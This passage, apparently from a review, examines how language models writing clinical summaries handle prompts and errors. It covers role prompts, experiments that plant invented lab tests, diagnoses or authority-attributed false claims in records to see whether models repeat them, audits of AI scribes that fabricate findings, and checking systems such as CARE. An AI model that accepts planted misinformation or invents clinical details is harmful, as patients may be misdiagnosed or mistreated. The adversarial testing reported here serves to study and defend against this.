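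The long version of the extraction role, which produced the gain of 0.65, also contained a grounding instruction. It describes a specialist who will "never fabricate or hallucinate information that is not present in the given text". The shortest version was "You are a data extraction specialist". Because the long version added both the ban on fabrication and other details about the specialist's skills, the gain can't be credited to the job title. Developers who report that a role made their summaries more accurate may also be crediting the job title for the effect of other wording, if their role included words such as "careful" or "faithful to the record".

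In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), medicine was among the fields that gained from persona prompting. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open questions in six fields, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table compares three of the study's prompts: no role, a general expert role, and a detailed role that software selected to match the question.

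| Quality | No role | General expert | Matched role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 |

Roles made answers deeper but less clear, and accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. In medicine, the average score across all qualities rose from 4.394 without a role to 4.457 with a matched role. This gain of 0.06 points was statistically strong but small. It came from a system that picks a new role for each question rather than using a fixed line such as "You are a physician".

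Matched roles did best on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs. Answers without a role scored higher on requests for explanation. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the caution and structure that an expert brings to advice. In a summary, warnings that the doctor never gave would be hallucinations, and the loss of clarity would matter just as much.

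### The best case for a role

Roles can still be useful. They seem most likely to help a clinical summary achieve the right register, a sensible order and enough detail for its reader. A role may bring in conventions of a discharge letter that the developer would forget to list. In six of the eight models that Ji and colleagues tested with roles, answers became significantly more complete and usable as documents. Presentation also seemed to affect whether the doctors at Imperial would sign a summary.

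It is unknown whether the role improved the register of the answers, because Ji and colleagues scored register only in the answers with roles. Those answers received between 76 and 93 out of 100, but the human markers often disagreed with the judge about register.

There is better evidence that prompts can suit a summary to its reader, though the prompts tested described the reader instead of the writer. In *PERCS*, Salvi, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 500 medical research abstracts for four kinds of reader, and two physicians corrected the results. The final summaries averaged 271 words for laypeople and 166 for medical experts. For one abstract, the expert version used the term "C-reactive protein" without explanation, while the lay version explained that doctors often measure this protein because it usually rises during an infection.

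That explanation may not have been in the abstract, so writing for laypeople may require background that a strict grounding instruction would forbid. Salvi and colleagues also gave GPT-4 detailed guidance on vocabulary and content for each reader and tested no prompt without a named reader, so they didn't measure the effect of naming one by itself.

Naming the reader could still be safer than assigning a role. In a prompt for a patient summary, "write for someone with no medical training" requests simple language without giving the model a less knowledgeable role. Telling a model to be a layperson lowered accuracy for some of the models Basil and colleagues tested. The Heidelberg prompt named both a writer and a reader, so any benefit of that line may have come from naming the reader.

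## False details planted in the record

Studies of clinical summaries usually check the model's text against the source record and assume the record is right. But a clinician can mishear a patient, mistype a result or copy a diagnosis that no longer applies, and a model may repeat the mistake or build on it. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks* by planting one invented detail in each of 300 case descriptions. On average, six models treated the detail as real in 66% of their answers, and a one-line warning lowered this to 44%.

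A hospital can't simply add such a warning to its summary prompt, because telling the model to doubt what it reads conflicts with the grounding instruction to rely on the record.

### 300 cases and one warning

The invented detail was a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a disease. In a hypothetical case, a man with chest pain might have raised levels of "serum velorin", a substance that doesn't exist. Physicians checked the cases, which came in short and long versions with the same medical content.

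The models answered under standard settings, under standard settings with the warning, and at a temperature of zero. This produced 5,400 answers, 300 per model under each condition. An answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), an answer passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or never mentioned it.

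*AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, describes the warning as a one-line reminder to the model that the information provided might be inaccurate. The table shows the warning's effect on the percentage of answers that accepted the invented detail. The row for the other five models is calculated from the two published rows.

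| Model | Standard settings | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 23 |
| Average of the other five | 69 | 48 |
| Average of all six | 66 | 44 |

GPT-4o accepted the false detail least often. The worst model, a distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained to imitate it), accepted the detail in about 83% of its answers under standard settings. The reminder cut the average error rate by a third, though one of the senior researchers told Mount Sinai that it had cut errors "nearly in half". GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half, so the other models benefited less on average.

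Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. Setting it to zero, which some developers expect to prevent invention, made no significant difference here, perhaps because elaborating on the false detail was often the most likely continuation.

### What the test leaves out

The models had to interpret the cases, not summarise them. An answer passed if it ignored the invented test, whereas a summary that left out a test result might contain an omission. The single rate also doesn't show how much harm each answer could do. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) makes this objection to hallucination rates in general, since acting on a made-up treatment protocol could do a different amount of harm from relying on a made-up citation.

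*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, classes the experiment as not mimicking real-world use, because the researchers deliberately misrepresented the facts. Unintentional errors in real records can be just as false, so intent alone seems a weak objection. A bigger difference is that the planted tests and diseases don't exist, so a model with enough medical knowledge could flag "serum velorin" as unfamiliar. Most mistakes in real records involve real drugs, real diseases and believable numbers, and medical knowledge helps much less in spotting them.

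### Later models

All six models are now old. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with GPT-5, which accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a warning, the rate fell to 7.67%, which would be 23 of 300 answers.

GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o without the warning and much better with it. This may be because GPT-5 follows instructions more closely. If so, a prompt to trust the record could also have a stronger effect on GPT-5 than on older models.

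Models released since then still have the problem. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added false claims, each supporting a wrong answer, to 10,932 medical questions and tested 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a single false claim in the prompt, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning abandoned 65.0% of the answers it had originally got right, and GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning abandoned 36.1%.

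In the same study, false claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, misled the models 69.5% of the time, compared with an average of 51.5%. But when the prompt contained a true statement supporting the right answer as well as false ones supporting every wrong answer, the models abandoned only 18.7% of their correct answers. A false entry may therefore do less damage if the correct information appears elsewhere in the record.

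These were exam-style questions, and the false claims were mostly about medicine in general, not about what had happened to a particular patient. Some of the failures may also have been reasonable, since clinicians, students and researchers judged that the original answer remained correct in only 84.3% of 89 reviews. However, Zhou and colleagues gave the models only one sentence of false context, and a hospital record can contain many.

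### A penicillin allergy the patient doesn't have

A summary can match its source record exactly and still be wrong about the patient. A false entry copied from the record doesn't count as a hallucination in studies of summaries, but accepting a false entry did count as one in the experiment with invented details.

A false allergy in the record can affect a patient's treatment. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a paper on a collection of data from discharge summaries, notes that recorded penicillin allergies are often inaccurate. Patients with this label receive more broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill a wider range of bacteria, and have more antibiotic-resistant infections. AI scribes can add false allergies too. Fox and colleagues found a consultation about chest pain in which the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A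 doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

Suppose a woman had a viral rash as a child while taking penicillin, and her record has said "allergic to penicillin" ever since. She has no allergies, but nobody has tested her. A model summarizing her record could handle the entry in several ways.

| Summary | Faithful to the record? | True of the patient? |
|---|---|---|
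| "Allergic to penicillin" | Yes | No |
| Nothing about allergies | No, an omission | Makes no claim |
| "No known allergies" | No, a hallucination | Yes, by luck |
| "Penicillin allergy on record; no allergy test found" | Yes | Yes |

A grounding instruction favours the first version. A warning that the record may be wrong could produce any of the other three, two of which would be dangerous if the model produced them routinely. Another woman with the same words in her record might have a real, potentially fatal allergy. If nothing else in the two records shows which allergy is real, no prompt can make the model drop the false entry and keep the true one.

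Deleting a real allergy is also more dangerous than keeping a false one, since it may lead to a fatal reaction rather than a less suitable antibiotic. Grounding is therefore the safer rule for allergies, even though it preserves errors. The doctor can ask the patient about the rash or order a test, but a model working from the record alone can do neither. This is the reverse of the problem with the Spanish rehabilitation reports, where doctors could write true things that nobody had documented.

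### Planted diagnoses in real hospital records

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) report the closest test of a grounding instruction on a flawed record in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. They studied what they call diagnostic overcall, in which a program records a possible diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support. In their example, a doctor writes that a cancer's return is "unlikely", but only to answer a patient who keeps asking about it. A model may treat this as evidence that doctors are seriously considering a recurrence.

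The researchers used records from an American hospital's critical care database. For each stay, a model rephrased one passage of the notes, then produced a second version that also mentioned a new diagnosis as possible or not yet excluded. Six other models each wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary from both versions of the record. The versions differed only in the planted diagnosis, so if that diagnosis appeared only in the second summary, the planted text probably caused it.

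The prompt contained a role, "You are a clinician writing the discharge summary", and a strict grounding instruction. Every clinical statement had to be supported by the notes, and if the notes hedged a finding, the summary had to hedge it the same way. The table shows how often each model included the planted diagnosis in its summary. "Related" diagnoses often occur with the patient's main disease, and "unrelated" ones rarely do. The last column shows how accurate another model rated the summaries of the unaltered records, on a scale from 1 to 5.

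| Model | Related (%) | Unrelated (%) | Rated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.2 | 23.9 | 2.72 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 24.6 | 16.1 | 2.66 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10.2 | 6.0 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.7 | 7.3 | 2.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2 | 6.5 | 2.48 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 5.8 | 2.5 | 1.92 |

As the prompt asked, the models almost always described the planted diagnosis as possible, and at most 0.6% of summaries stated it as confirmed. The two models with the highest accuracy ratings also repeated planted diagnoses most often. A model that picks up more of a record's true details may pick up more of its false ones too, though six models are too few to establish this.

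Most summaries left out the planted diagnosis, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models detected the error. The diagnosis was one remark in a long record, and summaries leave out most remarks. Longer insertions seemed more likely to appear in the summary. In one set of records, the main model repeated 6.6% of diagnoses planted in one to six added words and about 14% of those planted in seven to twelve.

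A clinician on the research team then checked 24 pairs of summaries from the main model. In ten of them, the planted diagnosis was not a genuine overcall, usually because it was reasonable given the record. The model repeated seven of the 14 genuine overcalls, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. This 50% rate is not typical, because the researchers chose half of the pairs from cases where the model had repeated the diagnosis.

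Ordinary quality scores did not reveal the problem. In 70 comparisons of scores between summaries with and without the planted diagnosis, Liu and colleagues found two statistically significant differences, fewer than the three or four expected by chance alone.

The study didn't test the prompt without its role or grounding instruction, or with an added warning. It therefore shows that planted errors can survive both instructions, but it doesn't show that either instruction makes them more likely to survive.

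An error could also spread, because once a doctor files an AI summary, it becomes part of the source record for the next one. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted AI summaries of earlier notes until they made up a quarter of the record. Compared with inserting copied human text of the same length, this lowered by about 2 to 5 percentage points the share of claims in the new summary that the doctor's own version supported. For the main model, the share of claims that contradicted the doctor's version hardly changed, so the new summaries seem to have gained extra detail more than outright falsehoods.

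### Could a flag satisfy both instructions?

If the model flagged doubtful entries, the summary could keep what the record contains and the reader would know which entries to check. The last version of the penicillin entry works this way.

The rest of the prompt has to permit the model to question the record. Liu and colleagues told their models not to add "degrees of certainty that the notes do not already state". A model that called a recorded allergy doubtful would break that rule, even if it was right. A developer could make an exception for remarks about the record itself, such as "no test found" or "two entries disagree", and require the model to put them beside the original entry without replacing it.

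Contradictions within a record are the best candidates for a flag. If the allergy list includes penicillin and a later letter records that the woman took amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without a reaction, the model can report both with their dates. It needs some medical knowledge to connect them, but every fact in the flag comes from the record. Flagging "serum velorin" is harder because the only evidence against it is the model's general knowledge. If a false entry is plausible and nothing contradicts it, the model has no good reason to flag it over the hundreds of others.

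*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes a system that looks for such conflicts by comparing what a patient tells a health coaching program with the clinical record. It classifies each mismatch and separately flags any that could put the patient at immediate risk. The system gives less weight to an old medication list but treats a recorded allergy as authoritative however old it is. This protects patients with real allergies, but it could also keep the woman's false label in place unless someone acts on the flag.

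In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Omar and other researchers, physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes. The basic prompt asked 20 models directly to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, an account of the study. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models still accepted the false recommendation in 46.1% of these prompts, compared with 8.9% for false claims from social media. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, which several models accepted.

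The average includes many small models. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% across all the material. Models were more likely to accept a false claim when it was presented as confirmed by a senior clinician, which is a concern for hospital records because senior clinicians sign much of the text.

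The study measured how often models accepted false claims and how well they recognised faulty arguments, but not how often they rejected true statements. That rate also affects how useful a model's flags are. Suppose a record has 200 entries, two of them false, and a model flags half of the false entries and 5% of the true ones. The doctor sees about 11 flags, and only one marks a real error. Doctors who get ten false alarms for each real one will probably stop reading the flags.

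A more recent experiment suggests that asking a model to check can help, though it involved unsafe requests, not false records. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that researchers gave 20 models short reminders to verify or escalate a request that conflicted with safety. Harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The models chose from a list of actions that already included a suitable response. A model writing a summary would have to notice the doubtful entry and word the flag itself.

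None of these experiments tested a doubt flag in a clinical summary. The paired records that Liu and colleagues built would suit such a test. Researchers could run the same grounded prompt with and without the flag, then count how many planted diagnoses the model flagged, how many true ones it flagged by mistake, and how many true ones it left out.

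## Errors in deployed AI scribes, and checks made after the summary is written

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in the experiments so far. Clinics buy AI scribes as finished products, and vendors rarely publish the prompts, so studies of these products can show which errors remain but not whether a role, a template or a grounding instruction prevented others. Some errors also come from speech recognition, which happens before the model processes the prompt.

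### Eleven scribes and eighteen clinicians

In April 2026, researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration published a comparison of AI scribes with clinicians. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, produced notes from recordings of five staged primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The maximum score was 50 points, across ten qualities that included accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

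The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits. The table shows three of the results. The first is from HealthDay (2026), and the other two are from Epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

| Visit | Clinicians | AI scribes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |

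The back pain result, which made the headlines, was not typical. Two of the recordings had accented speech, one had background noise and one had people talking through masks. According to The Hospitalist, the gaps were wider with noise and masks. If a scribe fails to pick up a patient's mention of numbness, no instruction to the writing model can put it in the note.

Differences between the raters may also have contributed to the 23.5-point gap. NEJM Clinician reports that six people scored each note. With 30 raters and five visits, each visit probably had its own group of six, and some groups may have been stricter than others. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same rating scale in which two sets of scores for 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07. Averaging six raters' scores helps, and the gap is too large to dismiss, but the scores are a rough measure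 of quality, not a count of errors.

The raters saw unedited drafts, so the study can't show how good the notes would have been after a doctor corrected them. The researchers' contracts also barred them from reporting results for individual vendors.

### The Ontario auditor's findings

The Auditor General of Ontario reviewed how the province had approved 20 AI scribes for health care providers to buy (*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, 2026). Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, had given every vendor the same two simulated recordings and asked medical professionals to assess the resulting notes. The assessors found inaccuracies in the notes from all 20 approved products.

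| Error | Products |
|---|---|
| Invented information, such as a referral for therapy | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one recording | 17 of 20 |
| Missed such details in both recordings | 6 of 20 |

One invented statement was "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recordings. A later doctor could take this as a reason not to examine the patient.

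The figures are shares of products, not of notes, so a scribe with one small fabrication counts the same as one with many. They may also be too favourable, because vendors processed the recordings themselves and could have run each one several times and submitted the best note. Vendors did have to sign a statement that nobody had edited the notes.

Accuracy made up 4% of the score that decided which products to approve, while a business presence in Ontario made up 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a product could score zero on it and still be approved. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give accuracy more weight, arguing that its mandatory requirements already covered the issue.

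About 5,000 doctors in the province use the scribes, according to Futurism. *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (105.9 The Region, 2026) reports the responsible minister's response that practitioners will always review the notes. The auditors found that guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had.

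### What was wrong with one note in three

Fox and colleagues audited 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations and found a verified error in 31.3% of the notes. Their audit is the most detailed account of what goes wrong. The table shows the five largest groups of errors, with the number of findings and the estimated number of distinct errors in each.

| Group | Findings | Distinct errors | Example |
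|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | Half the prescribed dose of paracetamol |
| Patient's name or sex | 93 | 49 | A patient named "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | Advice for gastroenteritis, but no mention of gastroenteritis |
| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | "Yesterday" turned into 9 August 2026 |
| History written up as an examination | 42 | 13 | Examination findings for a rash after a telephone call |

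The test probably caused some of the invented names and dates. In a clinic, the scribe can often take the patient's name and the date of the visit from the record, but here the products received only the consultation. Excluding invented names and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The names are still informative, because the products made up something specific when they could have left a blank. This resembles the pressure to fill empty fields that Usman measured, though nobody outside the companies knows whether these scribes use required fields. Fox and colleagues also didn't count how often a product correctly marked something as unknown.

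One of the three products wrote two notes for each consultation, each using a different template, which allows a limited comparison. The notes averaged 0.447 findings with one template and 0.461 with the other, and the product left out working diagnoses with both. Changing the template therefore made almost no difference to the number of findings, but two templates from one vendor may be very similar.

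Two clinicians checked samples of the language models' verdicts. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 errors that the models had verified, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the two also accepted all 13 possible errors that the models had rejected and the researchers had mixed in. Either the models were too strict and the true error rate is higher, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible mistake.

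### An invented neurological examination

Doctors have reported similar fabrications in their own clinics. Haysom (2025), in *AI scribes in practice*, collected examples from doctors at a webinar held by Avant, an Australian medical indemnity organisation. One doctor's scribe "made up a whole neurological exam". The doctor had described one or two neurological findings and suspected that the software had predicted the rest.

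That explanation is plausible because doctors usually record a neurological examination as a standard series of findings, such as strength, reflexes and sensation, so one real finding makes the others likely to follow. A doctor who later read that the patient's reflexes had been normal might wrongly conclude that a problem was new.

The report is a single anecdote that doesn't name the product or indicate how often this happens. But in notes from ten consultations, Fox and colleagues also found examination findings that nobody could have made, so the problem isn't unique to one doctor's software.

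### Linking statements to their sources

A developer who can't rely on the model to follow its instructions can add a check after the summary is written. The simplest check is to show readers where the information came from so they can compare the summary with the record.

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) tried this with patients admitted to a Boston hospital for heart failure. A language model extracted facts from earlier notes into a clinician-designed template, then turned them into a summary. A list at the end gave the type and date of each source note. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, using either the record alone or the record and the summary.

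| | Record alone | Record and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 10.30 minutes | 9.45 minutes |
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The physicians particularly valued the references for checking the summary, but some disliked having to scroll to the bottom to use them. The study had no comparison version without references, so it can't show whether the references helped anyone catch an error.

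Physicians who had the summary relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. Links from the summary to source notes protect patients only if someone follows them, and people may check less when a text looks well sourced. The linked note may also fail to support the statement. Links can't reveal omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no sentence to link from.

### Searching for omissions

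To find omissions, software has to decide which of the hundreds of sentences in a record matter and then check whether the summary covers them. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, used the summaries that doctors had written in the past to learn what matters. Their system works in four steps:

1. For 5,000 past hospital stays, GPT-5-mini labels each sentence in the notes by whether the doctor's summary reflected it.
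2. A much smaller model learns to predict these labels.
3. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks the sentences in the notes and keeps the top 100.
4. A language model compares those 100 with the AI summary and lists any that the summary doesn't cover.

Suppose a patient's notes include "kidney function worse since starting ibuprofen", but the AI summary omits this. If doctors usually mentioned such reactions in their summaries, the sentence will rank high and appear on the list. The writing model's prompt doesn't affect this step.

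Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one of them confirmed 56.4% of the candidates as clinically meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. When GPT-5-mini judged importance directly, without learning from past summaries, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. The system took less than 20 seconds per summary and cost between $0.03 and $0.13.

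The clinicians may have judged the candidates too generously, because each came with a short explanation by a language model and the researchers included none that they knew to be unimportant or already covered. The two clinicians also disagreed about 70 of the 250 candidates, so the share of useful warnings depends heavily on who reads them.

The number of omissions the system missed is unknown, because counting them would have meant reading the full records, which averaged about 580 sentences. It must miss some, since the 100 top-ranked sentences contained on average only 52% of those that GPT-5-mini's labels marked as belonging in a summary, although some of the rest may have repeated the same facts. The system may also have learned to repeat doctors' own omissions. If doctors rarely mention that a patient cares for a disabled relative, for example, it will rank that fact low.

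### A limit on missed errors

Bedi and colleagues published CARE in June 2026. It is designed to put a statistical limit on the errors a check misses, with separate procedures for hallucinations and omissions.

To detect hallucinations, GPT-5-mini rates each sentence in the summary five times, giving 1 if the record supports it, 0.5 if the record partly supports it and 0 if the record doesn't support it. The average is the sentence's support score. The software flags every sentence whose score is at or below a threshold, so a higher threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more correct sentences.

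An invented example shows how to choose the threshold. A hospital has 99 summaries in which someone has marked the hallucinations. It wants no more than 15% of future summaries to contain a hallucination that the software fails to flag. It tries four thresholds on the 99 summaries.

| Threshold | Flags per summary | Summaries with a missed hallucination | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 30 | 31% |
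| 0.4 | 2 | 19 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 12 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 5% |

With m misses among n summaries, the estimated limit is (m + 1) / (n + 1). For the threshold of 0.6, this is 13/100, or 13%. The 1 added to each count is for the next patient's summary, which is treated as a miss to be safe. The hospital would choose 0.6, the lowest threshold with a limit under 15%. For a limit of 5%, it would need the threshold of 0.8, and its doctors would have twice as many flags to read.

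The calculation assumes that the next summary comes from the same mix of patients and documents as the 99. If so, that summary is no more likely to be a miss than any of the others. A new summary-writing model or a different kind of patient could break this assumption, and the hospital would have to repeat the calibration.

Even when the assumption holds, a limit of 15% allows a missed hallucination in as many as 150 of 1,000 summaries. The limit also applies only to the average, so the rate could be higher for some groups, such as patients with unusually long records.

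The procedure for omissions limits the average share of a summary's omissions that the software fails to show. The software shows a source sentence only if it scores high enough for importance and low enough for coverage by the summary. Bedi and colleagues set the two thresholds together because adding one later can push the share of missed omissions above the limit. If an importance threshold lets through 90 of 100 omissions and a coverage threshold then removes 25 of them, the doctor sees only 65. When the researchers added an uncalibrated coverage threshold, the share of missed omissions rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on the type of document.

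With proper calibration, the average miss rate stayed below the 15% target for all five document types tested. The software flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinations.

### Revision and further training

A developer can send flags back to the model instead of showing them to a doctor. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (May 2026). The model turned doctors' accounts of hospital stays into summaries for patients. A detector marked doubtful phrases, the model revised them, and the cycle repeated until the detector found nothing or the process reached a set limit.

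The two detectors tried were a prompted language model and MedCAT, a program that recognises medical terms and can compare those in the summary with those in the source. The model was also trained on pairs of summaries, the original and the revision, and learned to prefer the revision, so that it would write a better summary at the first attempt. Clinicians counted the hallucinations without knowing which version they were reading.

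| Version | Hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 25 |
| Revision with the prompted detector | 22 |
| Further training on revisions | 15 |
| Training on doctors' summaries | 57 |

Revision with the better detector cut hallucinations from 29 to 22 (24%), and further training cut them from 29 to 15 (48%). Both percentages are uncertain because the counts are small. If errors were independent, a difference as large as the first would occur by chance about 40% of the time, and one as large as the second about 5% of the time.

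The original prompt had no grounding instructions. The prompt for revision without a detector told the model to treat the source as authoritative and not to invent diagnoses, medicines, procedures or dates, but hallucinations did not fall. This isn't a clean test of grounding, because the same prompt also asked the model to add missing information, which could have introduced new errors. The revision prompt used with the detectors was almost identical except for the marked phrases and the instructions for handling them. If the lower hallucination counts there are not due to chance, they probably come from the marks.

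Further training reduced unsupported statements from 21 to 7, but statements that contradicted the record stayed at 8. With MedCAT's marks, contradictions fell from 8 to 1, while unsupported statements rose from 21 to 24. A single percentage does not show this difference, which matters because a false claim that a patient has no allergies may be more dangerous than an unsupported remark about a hospital ward.

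Training on doctors' summaries nearly doubled the number of hallucinations. The model seems to have learned to add undocumented details, as in the study by Jeong and colleagues.

The researchers also gave two other small models further training, and one clinician counted the errors. Hallucinations fell from 26 to 13 in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 15 to 13 in Gemma 3 4B. Gemma had already done as well with the original prompt as Llama 3.1 8B did after training, so choosing a different model might have achieved as much as the training did.

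### Why the reductions can't be ranked

Major hallucinations fell by 75%, from four to one, when TORTUS rewrote a prompt. In the study by Seethakantha and colleagues, hallucinations fell by 24% with detection and revision. The two percentages are not directly comparable. TORTUS's researchers counted sentences with major errors in doctors' notes, while Seethakantha and colleagues counted hallucinated phrases of any severity in summaries for patients, and their rules allowed general medical advice that was not in the record.

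The starting prompts also differed, since TORTUS's already had a grounding instruction and the original Llama prompt had none. If a better prompt had first removed the easiest errors, revision might have had less to correct, or it might have removed a larger share of a smaller total. TORTUS's revision step also reduced some errors, but it used a different model and no separate detector.

A fair comparison would run one model on one set of records with the new prompt, with the revision step, with both, and with neither. The same clinicians would mark all four versions. This would also show whether the prompt and the revision step prevent the same errors or different ones.

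### Reviewers' time and false alarms

Roughly seven in ten flags in CARE's consultation notes were false alarms. The software flagged 13.7% of sentences, but only 4.4% of all sentences were hallucinations, and it caught 87.5% of those. With fewer than four flags per note, a doctor could still check them all quickly.

Long hospital records are a bigger problem for CARE. For one hospital's discharge records, it showed the reader an average of 236 of the 358 source sentences, so a doctor would have to reread most of the record. By the study's own labels, about five in six of these sentences were omissions, so a more accurate checker wouldn't shorten the list much, though a stricter definition of what belongs in the summary might. Checking one of these records also cost about $0.87, much more than with Lin and colleagues' system, but the two were tested on different records.

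In a small trial of CARE, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews. Working alone, they marked 50.4% of omissions. With CARE, they marked 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. Counting every omission that CARE listed, even those the clinicians ignored, raises the figure to 79.0%. The clinicians edited hallucinated sentences at similar rates whether or not CARE had flagged them, and reviews took about 11 minutes with or without CARE. The trial therefore doesn't show that CARE improved the final summaries.

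### Errors in the checking model

A checking model can make the same mistakes as the model it checks. CARE's limit is only as reliable as the labels used to set it, and these came from GPT-5, which is closely related to GPT-5-mini, the model that scored the sentences. If both overlook the same hallucination, the calibration treats that sentence as correct. When Bedi and colleagues simulated such shared errors, the share of summaries with a missed hallucination rose to 27% for one hospital's records, above the 15% limit.

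Labels from clinicians would avoid that problem, but clinicians can disagree about what matters. On a small set of consultation notes, CARE missed 6.7% of the omissions labelled by one clinician and 21.0% of those labelled by another. The second rate exceeded the software's limit.

The measured error rate also depends on which model does the checking. Fox and colleagues gave models from two companies the same strict instructions and possible errors to check. One confirmed an error in 27.8% of the notes and the other in 54.8%. A hospital that switched checking models could see its measured error rate double without any change in its scribe.

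Automatic revision makes false alarms more dangerous, because a model that acts on one may delete a real allergy, whereas a doctor who sees one loses a few seconds. Seethakantha and colleagues told their model to keep flagged text if it was accurate, but this safeguard depends on the model following its prompt. They did not count omissions, so it is unknown how many true facts the revisions removed.
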